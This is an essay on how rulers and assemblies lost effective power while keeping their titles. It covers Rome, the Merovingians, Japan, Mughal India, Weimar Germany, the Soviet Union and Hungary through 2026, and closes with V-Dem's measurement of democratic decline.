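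A better test of the Senate's power came in AD 41, when officers of the guard murdered Caligula and Rome briefly had no emperor. The consuls called the Senate together, and some senators proposed restoring the Republic. Meanwhile, the guard had found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and backed him as emperor. Within about a day, the Senate gave in. It still had its formal authority and wanted to use it, but it had too few soldiers.

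Tacitus writes that the provinces accepted the change to Augustus's rule because they had suffered from quarrels among powerful men and the greed of the Republic's magistrates. Augustus gave governors a salary, and they could not levy more than the set amount without an order from him or the Senate. Voters in the city of Rome lost their elections, but many millions of provincials who had never had a vote probably got somewhat better government. The Senate of Rome last appears in the historical record in 603, about 630 years after Augustus's settlement.

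### The last Merovingian kings

From the fifth century, the Merovingian family ruled the Franks in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. Their mayor of the palace at first headed the royal household, but by the late seventh century he was the leading figure in the government. In 751 the mayor Pippin sent King Childeric III to a monastery and took the crown.

In *The Life of Charlemagne*, Einhard describes how the last Merovingian kings kept their title while the mayor of the palace ran the government. The king, with his long hair and beard, sat on the throne and gave ambassadors answers that others had taught him or ordered him to give. He owned one country estate with a small income, and otherwise lived on whatever allowance the mayor chose to pay him. Once a year he rode to the general assembly in a cart pulled by oxen, and then rode home.

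If this is accurate, the kings had lost revenue, force, appointments and access all at once. But Einhard was hardly neutral. His hero Charlemagne was Pippin's son, and Einhard says in his preface that Charlemagne had cared for him in childhood and that he would be ungrateful not to write. Making the old kings look pathetic made Pippin's seizure of the throne look less like a crime. Einhard was also writing more than sixty years later, and he names the wrong pope. He says Pope Stephen ordered Childeric's removal, although Stephen did not become pope until 752. Even the ox-cart may have been a traditional ceremonial vehicle that Einhard chose to ridicule.

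In the better-known version, which royal annalists wrote down some forty years later, Pippin sent two churchmen to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right that the Franks had kings with no royal power. Zachary replied that it would be better to give the name of king to the man who had the power. That would make effective authority a reason for granting formal authority, a remarkable position for a pope. The reply also helped Pippin, and the annalists worked for his family. *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* accepts that Pippin became king but questions whether the pope was involved in 751 at all.

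Surviving royal charters are more trustworthy, because scribes wrote them at the time and for practical purposes. In 697 the court of King Childebert III ruled against Drogo, a son of the mayor Pippin II, in a dispute with a monastery over an estate. In 710 his court ruled against Drogo's brother Grimoald, who was then a mayor of the palace himself, and awarded the abbey of Saint-Denis, near Paris, the tolls from its fair. These judgments suggest that the king could do more than repeat what the mayor told him.

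The judgments don't prove that Childebert could have beaten the mayor's family on something it badly wanted. The family may have been happy to lose a few tolls to keep a powerful abbey on its side. Most of the surviving judgments also come from Saint-Denis, and an abbey has little reason to keep records of cases it lost, so a count of the mayors' defeats based on these documents will be too high. Still, in 710 a mayor had to answer a complaint in the king's court. By about 750 Pippin was hearing cases that involved the same abbey and giving judgment in his own name as mayor. The name of the judge is therefore a useful sign, and anyone with a collection of charters could have tracked it.

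Control of armed force again seems to have shifted early. Pippin II defeated a rival mayor and his king at the battle of Tertry in 687. His son Charles Martel had to fight for the position again, and by 719 he had beaten the last king to fight him. According to the foreword of another edition of Einhard's *The life of Charlemagne*, Charles paid for his army by seizing church lands and using them to support soldiers who served him as heavy cavalry. These men owed their living to the mayor. Charles also filled important posts with his own people, and one of his nephews held three bishoprics and two abbeys. The mayors always had easy access to the king, since they ran the palace and several of the later kings came to the throne as boys.

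King Theuderic IV died in 737, and Charles did not appoint another king. For six years the Franks had no king, while Charles and then his sons led the armies and governed. Some scribes dated their documents by the number of years since Theuderic's death. This vacancy is the closest parallel to the founder's illness in the family firm, and it is strong evidence that the king's decisions by then made no difference. But in 743, when Charles's sons were facing revolts, they put Childeric III on the throne. They would hardly have done so if the title had been worthless. A king who decided nothing could still make it easier for others to obey those who governed, as Bagehot argued about the British Crown.

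How long the kings kept the throne after losing power depends on which evidence one believes. They kept it for 64 years if they lost power at Tertry, 40 if they lost it when Childebert III died in 711, and 32 if they lost it with Charles's victory in 719. Einhard's story suggests the longest figure, but the charters support the shorter ones. Pippin's family and its followers gained from the change of dynasty, and nothing suggests that ordinary Franks had more say under the new kings than under the old.

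### Emperors, shoguns and regents in Japan

In Japan the same thing happened at several levels of government. The emperors in Kyoto had shared power with noble regents, and later with retired emperors, for some three centuries before warriors took part of it. In 1185 the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo, who had just won a civil war from his base at Kamakura in the east, got the court's permission to appoint military governors in the provinces and stewards to keep order and collect dues on private estates. In 1192 the court gave him the title of shogun, or supreme general.

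The court still had a good deal of power. It appointed civil governors, ran its own law courts and drew an income from its estates. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on the country's warriors to destroy the government in Kamakura, and lost the war within about a month. The victors exiled three retired emperors, removed the reigning one, a small child, and put their own stewards on about 3,000 estates that had belonged to the losing side. They stationed two deputies in Kyoto to watch the court. In later decades Kamakura had a large say in who became emperor. The number of estates with a Kamakura steward would have been a good sign to follow, because it measured both revenue and local force and was already rising before 1221.

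By that time the shogun had lost control too. Yoritomo died in 1199 and left two young sons, whose mother, Hojo Masako, came from a minor warrior family. Her relatives had access to the heirs from the start. In 1203 her father removed the elder son and took charge of the shogunate's administrative office, which handled its finances. In 1213 her brother also took over the board that controlled the shogun's warriors. An assassin killed the younger son in 1219, and from then on the Hojo chose the shoguns. They ruled as regents and never took the title of shogun.

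The shogun's age is the countable sign here. Six more shoguns held the title between 1226 and 1333, and all were children when they received it, aged from about two to about thirteen. The Hojo sent the first five back to Kyoto, usually once they were old enough to attract followers. The regents signed the government's legal judgments with a closing formula stating that they acted on the orders of the lord of Kamakura, even in the late 1260s, when he was a toddler.

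The regency then began to lose power too. Hojo Tokiyori resigned as regent in 1256 and became a monk, but he went on making the important decisions at private meetings in his house. An observer who had rightly watched the regent in 1230 would have been watching the wrong office by 1260. After Tokiyori's death, the head of the main Hojo line mattered more than whoever was regent, and by the 1310s the family's household stewards were running much of the government.

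Much of the narrative comes from the shogunate's chronicle, the *Azuma kagami*. Its compilers worked around 1300, when the Hojo were in charge, and they make Yoritomo's elder son look so unfit to rule that his removal seems justified. Einhard's account raises a similar problem. The main outline doesn't depend on the chronicle, however, because temples and warrior families kept hundreds of the signed judgments to defend their claims to land.

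Warriors outside the Hojo family also gained something under its rule. The regents set up a council in 1225 and issued a legal code of 51 articles in 1232, and warriors with land disputes could argue their cases under written rules. Under Yoritomo, they had depended far more on his personal favour. Those who benefited were a fairly small class of armed landholders.

The shogunate fell in 1333, 114 years after the Hojo began choosing shoguns. The emperor Go-Daigo, who had helped to bring it down, tried to govern in person, but one of his generals drove him out after three years. New lines of shoguns followed. The Tokugawa family, which held the title from 1603, issued regulations in 1615 instructing the emperor to devote himself to learning. Under the Tokugawa, an official in Kyoto also supervised the emperor's contact with the great lords. In the 1620s the shogunate cancelled honours the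 emperor had granted to senior monks.

In 1858 the shogun's ministers sought support for an unpopular trade treaty with the United States by asking the emperor Komei to approve it. They seem to have expected a formality. Komei refused, the government signed anyway, and its opponents gathered around the court. Ten years later they abolished the shogunate in the name of Komei's teenage son. The office of emperor had survived for 647 years after the defeat of 1221 and outlasted the shogunate, which had taken its power, although the new leaders mostly made the decisions themselves.

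### The Mughal emperor and the East India Company

Around 1700 the Mughal emperors ruled most of India. Over the next half-century the governors of the big provinces began passing their posts to relatives and keeping the taxes. Bengal was the richest province, and by the 1740s its governors, the nawabs, had largely stopped sending revenue to Delhi. The emperor lost this money to his own officials before any foreigners took it.

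The East India Company was a London trading firm with a private army. In 1757 it defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey and replaced him with an ally. In 1764, at Buxar, it beat a coalition that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and another nawab it had driven out. In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring regions. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, and he received two districts to support him.

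The emperor arguably came out ahead at first, since he was selling a right he could not use. His signature made the Company a Mughal official rather than a group of foreign merchants taking taxes by force. The historian Ghulam Husain Khan, who came from a family of Mughal officials, complained that the deal took less time than the sale of a donkey.

The nawab lost much more. Earlier in 1765 the Company had made a new and very young nawab give up most of his army and accept a deputy of its choosing. It then paid him an allowance out of the taxes of his own province:

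| Year | Nawab's yearly allowance (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1765 | 5.4 |
| 1766 | 4.2 |
| 1770 | 3.2 |
| 1772 | 1.6 |

That is a fall of 70% in seven years. The Company stopped the emperor's payments altogether in the early 1770s, after he had moved to Delhi under the protection of a rival power, the Marathas. When a payer can cut an allowance without consequences, it is a clear sign that the payer is in charge. This sign came too late to warn of the loss of power, since the army had gone before the first payment, but it came before the loss was publicly acknowledged. The Company left tax collection to Indian deputies until 1772 and kept up the appearance of Mughal rule in Bengal for much longer.

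Robert Clive, who had negotiated the grant, wrote privately to his colleagues in January 1767 that the nawab had nothing left but "the name and shadow of authority", and that the Company must nevertheless appear to venerate it. Ruling openly would have alarmed rival European powers and raised awkward questions in London. Clive's letter is better evidence than most of what survives from Rome or Francia, because he wrote it at the time, for people who needed to know how things worked, and it agrees with the complaints of Indian observers who disliked him.

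This arrangement did great harm in Bengal. A famine began in 1769, and British officials guessed that it killed a third of the population, though later historians think that is probably too high. In 1772 the new governor, Warren Hastings, reported that net revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. The Company had the money but could claim to be only a tax collector, since public order was the responsibility of the nawab, who had no money. Shareholders and Company servants gained, while taxpayers could appeal to nobody with the power to lower their taxes.

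The Company gained control over access to the emperor last. Its troops took Delhi in 1803, and after that Shah Alam lived on a British pension while a British official, the Resident, supervised the palace and its correspondence. The use of his name was a very poor guide to his power. He died in 1806, but the Company went on striking rupees in his name in Bengal until 1835. For decades the coins all carried the nineteenth year of his reign, partly because money-changers had been charging a discount on coins with older dates.

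In May 1857 Indian soldiers who had mutinied against the Company rode to Delhi and asked the 81-year-old emperor, Bahadur Shah, to lead them. He had no army or treasury and little choice in the matter, but his name helped turn the mutiny into a much wider rebellion. The British tried him after retaking the city and exiled him to Burma in 1858. The office had lasted 93 years after the grant of 1765 and 55 years after the fall of Delhi in 1803.

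### What the cases have in common

The order in which control moved was not the same everywhere:

| Institution | Order in which it lost control | From loss of control to end of office |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Senate and assemblies | Force, revenue, governors' posts, elections | About 630 years (Senate) |
| Merovingian kings | Access and force, then revenue and appointments, then the law courts | 32 to 64 years |
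| Japanese emperors | Local force and revenue, then the succession, then access | Never ended |
| Shoguns under the Hojo | Access, administration and finance, command of warriors, then choice of the shogun | 114 years |
| Mughal emperors | Provincial appointments and revenue, then force, then access | 93 years |

The dates behind this table are rough, and another historian could reasonably swap some of the steps, but one pattern holds up fairly well. Where outsiders or rivals took over, as in Rome and Bengal, they won through armies and gained access to the ruler late. Where members of the household took over, as with the Hojo, they gained access first and command of the warriors later. The Merovingian mayors were both household officers and generals, so their case fits either description. Anyone looking for early signs would therefore need to know where the threat was likely to come from.

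In all of these cases, the new holders of power kept the old office because they needed the Senate's votes, a king on the throne or the emperor's grant to make other people obey. Ceremonies, titles and coins are therefore nearly useless as signs, since the people who had taken the power maintained them. The better signs were acts that harmed somebody's interests, like a judgment against the mayor's family or a cut in the nawab's allowance. Most of these signs still changed after the decisive battle, when people close to events already knew who had won. They would have been useful to people further away and to those who had to judge whether the loss was temporary.

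The cases also have a serious defect as evidence, because all of them were chosen for having ended in a loss of power. A sign that appears in all of them could be just as common where institutions kept their power. Some child rulers, for example, later governed in their own right. The Mughal emperor Akbar came to the throne at thirteen in 1556, while his guardian Bairam Khan ran the army and the government. Akbar dismissed him four years later and became the most powerful ruler of his dynasty. Louis XIV of France became king at four, left the government to Cardinal Mazarin until 1661, and then governed in person for 54 years. Among the Merovingians, an earlier mayor named Grimoald, an uncle of Pippin II, put his own son on a Frankish throne in the 650s. His enemies captured and killed him, and the Merovingian kings kept the throne for almost another century.

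Suppose that 100 rulers came to the throne as children with a powerful minister in charge, and that ten of them never recovered control. Someone who studied only those ten would find a child ruler in every case and might conclude that this was an excellent warning sign, but raising the alarm at every such accession would be wrong 90 times out of 100. To find the real figure, a historian would have to list all the child rulers and trace what happened to each. This is difficult because uneventful regencies leave far fewer chronicles, trial records and self-justifying letters than those that ended in a change of dynasty.

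## How did modern parliaments lose power while still meeting?

Modern parliaments leave better records than regencies do. They publish the laws they pass, the days they sit and often how each member voted, so anyone can track the figures year by year without relying on hindsight. Germany in the early 1930s, the Soviet Union, and Hungary after 2010 all had parliaments that kept meeting while other people made the important decisions. The published figures fell sharply in Germany, but they had never been informative in the Soviet Union, and most of them looked normal in Hungary.

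### Germany, 1930 to 1933

The Weimar Republic, founded in Germany after the First World War, had an elected parliament, the Reichstag, which passed laws, approved the budget and could vote a chancellor out of office. Voters also elected a president, who had two powers that later proved important. Article 48 of the constitution allowed him to issue emergency decrees with the force of law when public safety was in danger, and Article 25 allowed him to dissolve the Reichstag, with new elections to follow within sixty days. The Reichstag could cancel any decree by a simple majority.

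The Reichstag's power to cancel decrees failed as a safeguard in July 1930. Heinrich Brüning had become chancellor in March without a majority, on the understanding that President Paul von Hindenburg would sign decrees for him if necessary. The chronology *July 1930*, from a German project on the history of the republic, records that the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit on 16 July, and that he then brought in a modified version by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and Brüning issued the plan again as a new decree, so taxes went up despite both votes.

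One of Brüning's officials had advised him in advance that the government should never let the Reichstag vote to cancel a decree, and would have to dissolve it first. In July the Reichstag held such a vote before the government dissolved it, but the vote made no difference.

In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and became the second-largest party. From then on, the threat of another dissolution was enough to keep the Reichstag from cancelling decrees. The new Reichstag had 577 members, so 289 votes would certainly cancel a decree. The Nazis, the Communists and the conservative Nationalists had 225 between them, and all three wanted to cancel the July finance decree. Their motions appear in the Reichstag's index of emergency decrees, now online as Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*. The Social Democrats' 143 votes would have given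 them a majority. But according to *December 1930*, from the same project, the Social Democrats voted against repealing Brüning's next set of austerity decrees because repeal could have led to another dissolution.

The Social Democrats were in the same position as the voters in the school budget referendum, because rejecting the decrees meant an election in which the Nazis would probably gain more seats. In return for their restraint, they negotiated concessions in the December decrees, such as freeing the unemployed from a health insurance contribution. The party therefore kept some effective authority, but used it in private talks with the chancellor, and the voting record shows only that it let the decrees stand.

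Historians usually cite these figures for the three years:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Decrees per law | Sitting days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 0.05 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 1.3 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 | 13 |

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* says that Hindenburg invoked Article 48 sixty times in 1932. The exact numbers depend on what one treats as a separate decree, but the increase is very large on any count.

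The ratio of decrees to laws was a late warning sign. There were about twenty laws for every decree in 1930, the year the government showed that it could override the Reichstag on the budget. A decree that raises taxes against parliament's will counts the same in this ratio as one on a minor matter. What happened after the Reichstag cancelled a decree on 18 July 1930 gave an earlier warning. The fall in sitting days is also ambiguous, because some of it was voluntary. In March 1931 the Reichstag adjourned itself until October, partly because the Nazis and Communists had made its sessions nearly unmanageable.

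By 1932 the government no longer needed the Social Democrats' toleration. In July the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree to dismiss the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, as an article in the legal journal JUSTICE recounts. In September he issued two economic decrees, which the chronology *September 1932* summarises. One gave businesses tax vouchers, and the other let employers who took on more workers cut wages for part of the week. When the Reichstag met on 12 September, a majority was ready to cancel them. Papen put a dissolution order on the speaker's desk while the deputies were voting. More than 500 voted against his government and only a few dozen for it, but the dissolution stood. The order's stated reason was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of the decree.

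Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Morsey's document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) counts 20 presidential decrees between that day and 23 March, more than twice the rate of 1932. One of them suspended basic rights after a fire at the Reichstag building. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, allowing the government to make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that conflicted with the constitution. The 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and only the Social Democrats voted against the act.

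After that, the Reichstag met 19 times and passed seven laws, while the government enacted 986, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. Seats still brought prestige and a comfortable income, so the Nazis used them to reward party officials. The Reichstag extended the Enabling Act when it was due to expire in 1937 and again in 1939, much as the Roman Senate had renewed Augustus's command. In 1943, Hitler extended it himself.

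The Reichstag had lost most of its effective power before Hitler took office. That power had gone to Hindenburg and a circle of officers, landowners and conservative politicians who wanted a government that did not depend on parliament. They believed they could control Hitler, but they lost power to him within months.

### When a parliament chooses decrees

German governments issued 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, by Morsey's count, and the parliament passed six enabling acts. Fewer decrees, 115, were issued from 1930 to 1932. The number of decrees by 1923 was a poor guide to the Reichstag's power over the next six years. Hindenburg hardly used Article 48 between his election in 1925 and the summer of 1930, and the Reichstag made laws in the ordinary way.

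Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*, argues that the centre parties saw this kind of delegation as a way to protect parliamentary government. The idea came from the First World War. On 4 August 1914 the Reichstag delegated its power over economic legislation to the Bundesrat, a council of unelected representatives of the German states, which had to report each measure and withdraw it if the Reichstag asked. The council had issued about 250 economic decrees by December 1915. The Reichstag almost never asked it to withdraw one. Its members mostly complained that the decrees were too few and too slow, especially on food. Some wanted to transfer the power to a chancellor or cabinet answerable to parliament, and Stibbe sees the enabling acts of October and December 1923 as this plan put into practice.

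The Reichstag also scrutinized the enabling acts it passed. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), covers all twelve acts from 1914 to 1933. Deputies amended most of the early ones before passing them, and in 1920 they changed how long the powers would last. The two acts of 1923 dealt with hyperinflation, and both had lapsed by February 1924.

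A high number of decrees doesn't by itself show that a parliament has lost power. A better test, from the earlier discussion of delegation, is how hard it would be for the parliament to take the power back. In 1923 the Reichstag only had to wait for a deadline. After July 1930 it could cancel a decree only if its members were prepared to fight another election while the Nazis were gaining support.

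Stibbe's argument leaves a problem, however, because a parliament can delegate sensibly and still set a precedent that helps someone else abolish it. Morsey thinks the early decrees and enabling acts got Germans used to seeing the Reichstag bypassed, or bypassing itself. The Nazis deliberately gave their own act a similar name and time limit, and Nazi jurists later defended Hitler's measures as a continuation of earlier practice.

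### The Supreme Soviet and the party congress

The Soviet constitution of 1936 made the Supreme Soviet the highest body of state power and gave it the exclusive right to make laws and the power to appoint the government. The Supreme Soviet had two chambers and was supposed to meet twice a year.

The Soviet Union's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, met for a few days at a time, and during the Second World War it sometimes missed a whole year. Between sessions, a small standing committee called the Presidium issued decrees, which the deputies later approved in a batch. Voters had one candidate to choose from in each district. For about half a century the deputies voted unanimously on practically everything.

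When the Soviet leadership changed, the Supreme Soviet and its Presidium confirmed, without changes, decisions already made elsewhere. On the evening of 5 March 1953, while Stalin was dying, senior party and state officials met for about forty minutes and divided up the government posts. The Supreme Soviet approved the result ten days later in a session of little more than an hour. In October 1964 the party's Central Committee removed Nikita Khrushchev as party leader, and the next day the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet dismissed him as head of government.

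Votes inside the party could still be close, and leaders made efforts to win them that nobody made in the Supreme Soviet. In June 1957 a majority of the party's top committee, reportedly seven against four, tried to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that, brought its members to Moscow and won.

The Supreme Soviet is therefore a poor example of hollowing. Like the Peruvian tribunal that Fujimori's constitution created, it had no power to lose, and its figures looked much the same in 1938 as in 1980. The party congress is a better example because it did lose power. It was formally the party's highest authority, and in the early years delegates argued there and sometimes split. In 1921, 336 delegates supported Lenin's position on trade unions, 50 supported Trotsky's and 18 supported a third group. In 1925 an opposition led by Grigory Zinoviev lost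 a vote by 559 to 65. By the next congress, in 1927, the leadership had expelled both Trotsky and Zinoviev from the party, and opposing votes had almost disappeared.

The congresses also became rarer:

| Party congress | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|
| Each from 1918 to 1924 | about 1 year |
| December 1925 | 1½ years |
| December 1927 | 2 years |
| June 1930 | 2½ years |
| January 1934 | 3½ years |
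| March 1939 | 5 years |
| October 1952 | 13½ years |

The interval between party congresses is close to an ideal leading indicator. It had begun to lengthen by 1925, when Stalin was still one of several leaders, and it grew every time. The underlying change was in appointments. Stalin became general secretary in 1922, and his office helped choose the regional party secretaries, who had a large say in which delegates came to the congress. A contemporary with a list of those appointments would have seen the problem sooner than one who waited for the congresses to become less frequent.

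After Stalin's death, congresses met regularly, roughly every five years, but the delegates still approved whatever the leadership put before them. The interval between congresses was therefore no use for detecting a recovery of their power.

The Supreme Soviet gained real power only in the last years of the Soviet Union. In October 1988 a few dozen deputies voted against decrees on demonstrations and police powers, apparently the first open dissent there in decades. The following year, after elections in which many districts had more than one candidate, a reorganised Supreme Soviet sat for months at a time and rejected several of the prime minister's nominees. The party leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had wanted a more active parliament, but it probably became more active than he intended.

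### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament. Two-thirds of the deputies could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could now change any rule in the country on its own. It changed the rules in an order that made each step easier than the last.

Fidesz started with the constitution. A clause required four-fifths of the deputies to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal that clause, and they did. Fidesz amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year. In April 2011 it passed a new one by 262 votes to 44, five weeks after introducing it, while most of the opposition stayed away. Because individual deputies had proposed the text, it did not need the public consultation required for a government bill.

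The Constitutional Court was the body most likely to object. Until the summer of 2010, the parties had to agree on candidates before parliament could elect a judge. Fidesz then changed the rules so that it could nominate judges alone. On 26 October the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on public employees' severance pay. Fidesz's leader in parliament proposed cutting the court's powers the same day. Three weeks later parliament removed most of the court's authority over taxes and budgets and passed the tax again. It then raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen a majority of the court's judges without the opposition.

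Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62. This removed about a tenth of all judges, including the heads of nearly half the lower courts, because the most senior judges were also the oldest.

Orbán's party also appointed senior officials to terms longer than a government normally lasts. The chief prosecutor and the members of a new media council got nine years, and constitutional judges got twelve. If parliament could not find a two-thirds majority for a new chief prosecutor, the old one stayed on. A Budget Council of three officials had to consent to every budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if there was no budget by the end of March. A future government with an ordinary majority could therefore face a new election within a year of winning one if two or three people appointed by its opponents refused to approve the budget. Many other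 laws, including those on elections and the courts, now required a two-thirds majority to change.

Rule by emergency decree came last in Hungary. The government declared a migration emergency in 2015 and a pandemic emergency in March 2020. Parliament then voted by 137 to 53 to let it rule by decree with no fixed end date. The pandemic emergency ended in June 2020, but another followed that autumn. In May 2022 Fidesz amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day and kept extending it.

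Some of the decrees had little to do with the emergency. In April 2020 the government turned the site of a Samsung factory in the town of Göd into a special economic zone. The factory's local business tax then went to the Fidesz-run county instead of the opposition-run town.

The objection about deliberate delegation applies here too, since the Hungarian parliament voted for the powers and could have withdrawn them. But Orbán's own deputies held the majority needed to withdraw them, and they rarely disagreed with him. The people who lost influence were the opposition and its voters.

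Anybody who had learned from Weimar to watch laws and sitting days would have missed all this:

| What an observer could count | What happened in Hungary |
|---|---|
| Elections | On schedule every four years |
| Laws passed | More than in the previous term |
| Sittings of parliament | Roughly normal |
| Constitutional amendments | 12 in the first year |
| Months until parliament cut the Constitutional Court's powers | 7 |
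| Constitutional judges chosen by Fidesz alone | A majority within three years |
| Emergency decrees | Few until 2020, then many |

The number of constitutional amendments rose first, but this is a weak sign, because a party that has just won two-thirds of the seats on a promise of change will change things. The court's loss of power is a much stronger sign, because within three weeks of ruling against the government, the court could no longer do so. Emergency decrees, the best-known warning sign from Weimar, became common only after Fidesz had been in power for ten years, and by then it hardly needed them.

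### Why each step could be legal

Orbán's method is known as autocratic legalism, in which elected leaders use their mandate and properly enacted laws to remove the checks on their own power. Courts and foreign governments struggle to oppose this because most of the steps exist somewhere in a healthy democracy. German constitutional judges also serve twelve years, and many countries make judges retire in their sixties. Long terms usually protect officials from the government in office, but they also protect a party from the next government if that party chose all the officials.

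Some of the steps also had a respectable explanation. When Fidesz added judges to the Constitutional Court, it gave the court a large new class of complaints from individuals. A court with more cases needs more judges, so critics could not easily prove that Fidesz was packing it. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey had made the same two changes earlier.

Legal review of one step at a time made the problem worse. In November 2012 the European Union's highest court ruled that Hungary's sudden cut in its judges' retirement age was unlawful age discrimination. The ruling was correct, but it covered only whether Hungary had treated older workers fairly. Most of the judges never got their leadership posts back because other people had already taken them.

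*How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) distinguishes authoritarian reversion, a rapid and nearly complete collapse such as a coup, from constitutional retrogression, a gradual decay through small changes that may each look harmless or even justified. Huq and Ginsburg found that the risk of reversion had fallen over the previous quarter-century while the risk of retrogression had risen sharply. Retrogression requires that competitive elections, the rights to speak and associate, and the rule of law in courts and administration all get worse at the same time, so a stronger president or a weaker court alone does not meet the definition.

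The requirement that all three decline together would have worked fairly well as a warning sign in Hungary. Parliament curbed the Constitutional Court in November 2010, passed a media law that December, and adopted a new electoral law in December 2011. All three areas had changed within twenty months of the 2010 election and more than two years before the next one. In 2014, Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote. Huq and Ginsburg wrote their definition with Hungary in view, so the fit is unsurprising.

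Weimar is hard to classify by their definition. The Reichstag lost its control over legislation between 1930 and 1932 while elections remained fiercely competitive, and the collapse of early 1933 was very quick. The slow weakening of one institution seems to have made a sudden reversion possible, which suggests that the two paths can combine.

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller has applied a related term, constitutional capture, to Hungary. It refers to the result, in which a party controls the people who interpret and enforce the constitution. The text still binds everyone else, but no one is in a position to stop the party from breaking or changing it. Reading the text alone won't reveal the capture, which depends on who holds the offices and who chose them.

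### The election of 2026

Fidesz lost Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. The Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, and parliament elected him prime minister on 9 May by 140 votes to 54, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Over sixteen years Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law, dominated the media and filled the courts. Hungarians could still vote it out, so they had kept more effective authority than many observers of autocratic legalism had feared.

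The size of Tisza's victory mattered as much as the victory itself, because amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the seats, or 133 of 199. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have had a comfortable majority, but Magyar would have had to govern for years alongside Fidesz's prosecutor, constitutional judges and Budget Council. The electoral law that Fidesz wrote in 2011 gives extra seats to the winner, and this time they went to Tisza.

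Magyar started with the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz deputies had elected in 2024. He called Sulyok a puppet of Orbán and said he also wanted a new constitution (Stan, *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*, 2026). On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended Sulyok's term, and Magyar threatened to impeach him if he would not sign it (Kurier, *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*, 2026). Sulyok signed five days later, which is about as close as a modern head of state is likely to come to Bagehot's example of a Queen who must sign her own death warrant. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

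The same amendment makes constitutional judges retire at 70 and limits members of parliament to twelve years. The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) notes that both rules affect allies of Orbán and that critics worried about damage to the rule of law. Their worry is reasonable. A new two-thirds majority had amended the constitution within weeks, removed a sitting official and used a retirement age to get rid of judges, and Fidesz had done all three too. An automatic warning system based on Hungary in 2010 would also have flagged Hungary in the summer of 2026.

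Magyar's supporters can reply that there was no other way to undo what Fidesz had done. Officials chosen to outlast an election defeat won't usually leave when asked, and a government that waits for their terms to run out may lose the next election first. Both sides have a point, and the counts can't show which is right, because dismantling a captured system requires many of the same acts as building one. Better evidence will come from how Tisza responds when judges it did not choose strike down something it badly wants. Fidesz took three weeks to respond to such a ruling in 2010.

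## Which parts of a democracy weaken first?

Hungary's governing party cut the powers of the Constitutional Court within seven months of winning the 2010 election, but it kept holding elections and lost one in 2026. One country's history can't show whether courts usually weaken before elections do. That takes comparable figures for many countries over many decades, and many researchers now use those from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

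### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

No public record shows whether a parliament would investigate a government that broke the law, so V-Dem asks experts. Most are academics who live in the country they rate or hold its citizenship, and usually five to ten of them answer each question. Each question covers one narrow matter, such as how far the government censors the media, rather than how democratic the country is. The experts choose a level on a scale, usually from 0 to 4, with a written definition for each level.

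Some experts are stricter than others. Suppose one lowers a parliament's rating from 3 to 2 in the same year that a stricter colleague lowers it from 2 to 1. A simple average would depend on which of them answered. V-Dem instead uses a statistical model that estimates how strict each expert tends to be, so it can treat the two answers as reports of the same fall. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings move against everyone else's, and reports a wider range of uncertainty where experts disagree. But the model can't correct for a shift in standards that all the experts share, so if they had all become gloomier that year, the figures would look the same as if the parliament had weakened.

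V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers the right to vote, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression and the quality of elections. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government.

### The order of decline in 69 episodes

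Autocratization is a substantial decline in a country's democratic qualities, whether sudden or gradual. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, studied all 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 that began in a democracy and had run their course. Democracy broke down in 62 of them and survived in seven. For each episode they followed 31 V-Dem indicators, which they sorted by who holds the government to account:

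| Kind of accountability | Who checks the government | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Other state bodies | 7 | Whether the legislature investigates the government |
| Diagonal | Media and civil society | 13 | Government censorship of the media |
| Vertical | Voters and parties | 11 | Whether elections are free and fair |

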